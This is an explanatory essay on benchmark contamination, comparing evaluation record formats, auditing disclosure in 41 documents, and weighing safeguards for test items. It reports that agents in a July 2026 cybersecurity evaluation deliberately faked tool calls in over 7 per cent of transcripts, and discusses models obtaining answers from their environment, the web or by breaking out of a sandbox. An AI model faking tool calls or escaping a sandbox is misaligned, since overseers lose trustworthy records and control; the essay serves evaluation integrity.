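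In Curation-Bench, Kang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge to label each agent's decisions as well grounded or shallow, and one of the agents was Claude Code running on the same model. The benchmark scores do not depend on those labels, but a comparison of how well the agents reasoned would. The judge's entry could read "Claude Opus 4.7, which also powers one of the agents under test."

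## Who keeps the record, and what gets disclosed

The ferry benchmark's author can record which bulletin a question came from and when it went online. Only the company that trained a model can find out whether the bulletin or the question was in its training data, and only the evaluator knows whether the model had a browser during the test. A full account of one score needs information from all three.

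| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which document did the item come from, and when did someone write and publish it? | The benchmark's author |
| Did the training data include the item or its source? | The model's developer |
| Which models wrote the synthetic training data? | The model's developer |
| Could the model search the web or read files during the test? | The evaluator |
| Did it find the answer there? | The evaluator, from the logs |
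| How many copies are on the web? | Anyone with a search tool, for a given date |

A release-side record accompanies the benchmark and describes its items, while a score-side record accompanies one model's score and describes how the evaluator obtained it. Angulo and colleagues argue that contamination should go in the score-side record, because a benchmark's author cannot vouch for what a model will find during someone else's test. They think an author can assess the four training routes once, at release.

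This understates their case for score-side records. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that a benchmark that is clean today may be in a later web crawl. The training routes also depend on the cutoff of the model under test, as they do for the ferry question.

Even the evaluator's logs can be wrong. After the July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' transcripts. They estimated that agents had deliberately faked tool calls in over 7 per cent of them. The fakes they found were conspicuous, and they searched for subtler ones without finding any, but successful tampering would leave no trace in a transcript. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state separately whether anyone monitored the test system from outside.

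### What the existing formats record

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for describing a whole benchmark, including its purpose, data, scoring and known limitations. OpenEval, the repository behind *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, has one entry per item, with the question, the reference answer and the models' responses.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine descriptions of benchmarks with scores from many sources and trace each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a reported 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Knowing the exact test matters for contamination because the parts of a benchmark can have different histories.

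The table compares these formats with the form that Angulo and colleagues propose.

| | BenchmarkCards | OpenEval | Evaluation Cards | Angulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | A benchmark | An item and the responses to it | A score and its benchmark | A score |
| Source | Origin, collection method, licence | Benchmark's name, version and links | As in BenchmarkCards | Status of the derivative route |
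| Dates | None | When the item entered the repository | When the evaluation ran | Status of the temporal route |
| Exposure count | None | None | None | None |
| Canary or hash | None | None | Optional hashes, no canary field | Can support the status of the direct route |
| Contamination | None | None | General warnings about the benchmark | A status for each of the five routes |
| Test conditions | Recommended method | Model settings, tools and prompt | Settings, test program and limits | Test program, attempts, network access, monitoring |

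A fifth format, the Contamination Transparency Card by Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark at release. According to Angulo and colleagues, it sorts overlap with training data into four tiers: exact copies, rewordings, translations or reformulations, and matches only in the type of task or reasoning. The first three tiers are direct contamination, and the fourth is distributional. The card has no tier for the ferry bulletin, which overlaps with the question's source but not with the question itself.

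None of the five is a full item record like the one for the ferry question. OpenEval comes closest in structure, but its source field identifies only the benchmark an item came from. An evaluator could find out that an item belongs to MMLU, but not which textbook its writer used.

If records can be linked, one format may not need to hold everything. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format for results, which Evaluation Cards uses as its source of scores. The format allows an optional file with the model's output on each item. If that file identifies each item by a hash, a program could match the outputs to an item record that the benchmark's author keeps elsewhere.

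Batzner and colleagues also give a good reason to record test conditions. Different evaluators reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B because they used different harnesses, the programs that put questions to a model and mark its answers. Someone who didn't know this could mistake the 15-point gap for a sign of contamination.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of the results they collected were missing at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the maximum length of a response. For the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6 per cent of these settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

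Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of its fields filled in. This figure probably reflects gaps in the platform as well as in authors' documentation, because many of the fields come from automatically generated benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card.

### A form that accepts "unknown"

The form by Angulo and colleagues has four fields:

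- scores for subgroups of items, such as common and rare diseases
- the elicitation budget, meaning the harness, the computing effort and the number of attempts the model had
- the contamination controls for each of the five routes
- whether the benchmark's author has published the procedure for generating new items

For each route, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An evaluator who enters "unknown" must also give the reason: nobody reporting the score could verify the answer, the evaluator did not check, or the answer is confidential. Readers can then tell whether the evaluator was unable to find out or did not try.

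Suppose that on 10 September 2026 an outside evaluator runs the ferry benchmark on a model with a cutoff of 31 August. The model can run programs in a sandbox, an isolated workspace with no network connection. The evaluator has checked the sandbox for stray answers and reads all the transcripts afterwards.

| Route | Status | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Unknown | Question public since April; the developer has not disclosed whether it filtered out the canary |
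| Derivative | Not controlled | Bulletin public since January |
| Temporal | Not controlled | Inquiry reported in June, before the cutoff |
| Distributional | Unknown | Evaluator did not test changed versions |
| Acquired | Unknown | No answers in the sandbox and no network, but nobody monitored the sandbox from outside |

The rule for the acquired entry covers three ways a model might get the answer, each treated as a level: finding it in the working environment, finding it on the web, or breaking out of the sandbox to get it. The evaluator can enter "controlled" only if every level that applies is controlled, and controlling the third requires outside monitoring. Telling the model not to look for answers does not count as a control at any level.

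This rule is hard to apply, even for the people who designed it. Their published example, for a genomics benchmark, marks the acquired route as "controlled" because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. But nobody had monitored the boundary, so under the rule the entry should be "unknown". They acknowledge this, and their checking program flags the entry.

The form also relies on honest answers. An evaluator can write "controlled" five times without evidence, and Angulo and colleagues accept that no outsider could verify most of these entries.

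### An audit of 41 documents

Angulo and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use their scheme to judge existing documents. They chose 12 developers' system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. Two coders who had not helped design the scheme read the documents independently, using a manual that the team had fixed in advance.

In each document, the coders picked the first capability score in the main text and rated how fully the document disclosed eight variables about that score. They gave each variable a 2 for a full report, a 1 for a partial report, or a 0 for no mention, or marked it as not applicable.

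The two coders practised on nine documents, so the main agreement figures come from 29 others that both judged suitable. The disclosure figures cover 38 documents, after one of the study's authors settled 98 disputed ratings.

| Variable | Identical ratings | Weighted kappa | AC2 | Fully reported | Mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup scores | 45% | 0.18 | 0.43 | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 48% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 13% | 92% |
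| Direct route | 69% | 0.33 | 0.68 | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative route | 79% | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal route | 83% | 0.31 | 0.88 | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional route | 79% | 0.00 | 0.77 | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired route | 55% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 5% | 38% |
| Regeneration | 59% | 0.35 | 0.69 | 11% | 50% |

Only two documents, both benchmark papers, fully reported how direct contamination was handled. The 5 per cent for the acquired route represents one practice document out of the 21 documents where the route applied. No document covered all five routes.

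None of the 12 system cards fully reported any of the eight variables. Benchmark papers reported elicitation budgets 21 percentage points more often than system cards did, the opposite of what Angulo and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that a system card covers too many evaluations to describe each one in detail.

The method may also undercount what developers disclose, because the coders ignored checks on any benchmark other than the one behind the first score. For example, Anthropic's detailed work on CharXiv and SWE-bench for Claude Mythos Preview would not have counted if the card's first score came from a different benchmark. The audit therefore measures what accompanies a typical score rather than the best disclosure in each document.

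### Why the coders disagreed

Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa in which a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts half as much as one between 0 and 2. Across the eight variables, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder rated five documents a second time, the two sets of ratings had a kappa of 0.84, so that coder was fairly consistent.

Some of the low kappa values result from how kappa is calculated. If one coder gives all 29 documents a 0 for the derivative route and the other gives 23 of them a 0, they agree on 79 per cent of the documents. Because the first coder never uses another rating, the agreement expected by chance is also 79 per cent, so kappa is zero. AC2, a measure less affected by such lopsided ratings, is 0.89 for this variable. The coders mostly agreed that documents did not mention the derivative route, but their agreement on documents that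 do mention it is still untested.

Pooling all eight variables raises kappa from about 0.21 to 0.46, although the coders' weighted agreement is 0.759 either way. Kappa rises because pooling mixes variables with different typical ratings, which lowers the agreement expected by chance from 0.693 to 0.554. The calculation changes from (0.759 − 0.693) / (1 − 0.693) to (0.759 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.554). Angulo and colleagues rightly treat the separate figures for each variable as the main result.

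Lopsided ratings cannot explain the disagreement over subgroup scores and the acquired route, because AC2 was also below the team's threshold of 0.6 for both. Angulo and colleagues consider the ratings of the elicitation budget reliable because their AC2 was 0.63. This seems generous, since the coders gave identical ratings less than half the time.

The two coders' ratings differed partly because they sometimes rated different benchmarks. They chose the same benchmark in only 25 of the 35 documents that both included.

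The two coders also disagreed about how much detail was enough. On 11 documents, one coder accepted the harness description and the other did not. In a later analysis, combining "partial" and "full" into one rating raised the pooled kappa from 0.46 to 0.56, while combining "absent" and "partial" raised it only to 0.49.

Ten of the 18 remaining disagreements about the acquired route were over whether the variable applied at all. One coder had marked it as not applicable for several agents that worked in a code repository, where they could have found answers. When a coder asked partway through the study whether the variable covered only internet access, the team told both coders that it covered anything outside the model's weights, including files and tools. Both then changed how they rated but still did not agree.

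Trained readers with a manual could not reliably agree on what a document disclosed, so records built by having people read and grade documents may be unreliable. Assigning a risk label requires a harder judgement, so readers' agreement on these labels should be tested before anyone relies on them.

Agreement can be better than this. When Reuel and colleagues sorted 730 recommendations from published papers by type and purpose, their two reviewers reached kappas of 0.865 to 0.895 on the simpler categories. Their task was easier because they had the text they were classifying in front of them and did not have to judge whether it was complete.

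The evaluator is better placed than a later reader to keep the record, because the evaluator knows which harness the test used. Evaluators could also record facts instead of grades. An entry such as "Network off. Model could read 12 files. Transcripts reviewed: 500 of 500" leaves less room for interpretation than "partially controlled", and a program could compute the status from it. Angulo and colleagues wrote their three-level rule for this purpose after seeing the disagreements, but they have not yet tested it.

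### The case for publishing items

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that openness can reduce contamination. Developers cannot filter out items they do not know about, and outsiders need the items to check claims of decontamination.

Open items also let people find faults that a total score hides. The OpenEval team analysed simple deduction puzzles from the bAbI benchmark, which ask which animal another animal fears. When the puzzles were grouped by models' results, the groups matched the puzzles' answers. For example, all 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" into another. The scores therefore partly reflected which animals a model tended to choose, not how well it reasoned.

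The objection to publishing items is that it spreads them. OpenEval's format puts the question and reference answer in the same entry, so a crawler collects both. The models' responses add worked solutions, which are hard to filter out, as Anthropic found with the AIME questions. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* that people copy public test sets into code repositories, forums and other datasets within months.

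The OpenEval team replies that authors can delay publication, restrict access or hold some items back, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work. The benefit for filtering also depends on developers choosing to filter, while the added exposure occurs either way.

### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Crawling before the release date | The chance to check items while the first scores are in use |
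| Registered access | Casual copying | Easy access, and any access for people the author refuses |
| Encryption with a public password | Automatic collection by crawlers | Very little |
| Published hash | Undetected changes to the items | Nothing, but a hash reveals nothing about an item's quality |
| Hidden test set | Direct contamination, if nobody leaks it | The chance to check the questions and answers |
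| Double-blind evaluation | Exposure to the developer during a test | The same, and any view of the model's weights |

Encryption burdens outsiders the least. The author encrypts the file and publishes the password next to it, so people can read the items but a crawler collects only meaningless characters. Angulo and colleagues also recommend a licence that forbids redistribution. The protection ends once someone posts a decrypted copy.

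Hashes work best alongside a delayed release. The author publishes the hash on the first day and the items a year later, so anyone can confirm that the items did not change in between. For a short answer, the author should add a secret random string before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could hash "A", "B", "C" and "D" and see which one matches.

Delayed release lets outsiders check the old scores, but once the items are public, they are no longer safe for testing new models. The author therefore needs a fresh set for each round.

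Hidden test sets are the hardest to scrutinize. Alam found Probity's seven ambiguous questions by rereading the filings. With a hidden set, only the author could do this check. One compromise is to publish most items and hide the rest. If the two parts are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public part may have trained on it.

Testing a closed model also exposes hidden items to its provider, as *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarks, noted. Evaluators usually cannot check whether a provider has kept the items after promising not to.

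### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a technical solution to this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, in partnership with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

Previously, either the evaluator had to show the developer the questions or the developer had to hand over the model's weights. In the pilot, the model and the questions are brought together inside an enclave, a sealed computing environment on Google Cloud. The evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the questions. Both sides can confirm this with cryptographic checks.

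The method protects questions better than a promise to delete them. But as with any hidden test set, the model may already have trained on the source documents. Google also cannot search its training data for questions it has never seen, so the evaluator and Google would have to arrange to run that search inside the enclave too.

People outside the partnership see neither the questions nor the weights, so they have to trust the evaluator's answer key and marking. They also depend on the security of an enclave that runs on Google's cloud service, when the model being tested is also Google's. Running the enclave on another company's machines would remove this overlap, but Google would then have to trust that company with its model. A second evaluator could check the benchmark without access to the model.

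### Questions that models can read but not train on

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing benchmarks in a form that models can use but not learn from. Ordinary next-token training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. This requires the tokens themselves. To answer a question, however, a model needs only the numbers it computed while reading, known as keys and values, and one further set of numbers for the last token. The author could therefore publish those numbers and the reference answers, but not the wording of the questions.

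The numbers differ between models, so an evaluator would need a way to convert them from the author's model to the one under test. With compression, all of MMLU would take up about 3.7 gigabytes.

Al-Lawati and colleagues' claim that this also prevents fine-tuning seems doubtful. If a model can answer from the published numbers, a developer can check its answers against the published key and reward the correct ones, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Someone might also recover the question by asking the model to repeat what it has just read. The proposed defences include adding noise, discarding some of the numbers and keeping the author's model private.

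Even if the defences worked, they would also keep people from reading the questions. An ambiguous item would be as hard to spot as in a hidden test set, unless the author showed the original wording to independent reviewers.

### Who pays for upkeep

Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation records as a public good, which everyone needs but no single organization has enough reason to build. Their project rewards major contributors with co-authorship. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, supported the OpenEval work. But the team warns that storage, corrections and help for contributors will need long-term funding.

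Angulo and colleagues had no outside funding. Because they lacked time and money, they did not have the practice documents rated again after revising the manual, and they had only one of the two coders do the repeat ratings. An edition was missing from MathArena in July 2026 for the same reason.

Exposure counts take more work to maintain than any other field because they go out of date. A benchmark's author has little reason to keep searching the web once the paper is out. A shared service can do it with less work, and Infini-gram mini's bulletin lets anyone submit a benchmark for checking. But in August 2026, the bulletin's newest crawl was over a year old. Evaluation Cards has a field for whether a benchmark is still maintained, but nobody had filled it in for any benchmark.

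The author could enter the source and dates once, a shared service could add dated exposure counts, and the evaluator could complete the score-side record on the day of the test. Under Every Eval Ever's rule for corrections, contributors cannot overwrite an accepted record, but they can add a correction or retract the record. The same rule would be suitable here because it would preserve old exposure counts.

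Incentives are harder to fix. A developer that reports contamination casts doubt on its own score, while one that reports nothing usually escapes attention. A benchmark author who labels many items "high" risk may put off users. Evaluation Cards does not grade anyone, but it at least shows readers which fields are missing. Angulo and colleagues hope that accepting "unknown" will make disclosure easier, though they worry that filling in the form could become a formality.

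All five formats are voluntary. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for third-party evaluations requires disclosure of the tools a model could use, the harness and the validity checks. These details would help readers judge the acquired route. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, specifies test conditions in detail but has no criterion for contamination.

Batzner and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as requiring reproducible risk assessments. A reproducible assessment can still be contaminated, because a model that has memorized the answers may get the same score every time an evaluator repeats the test.
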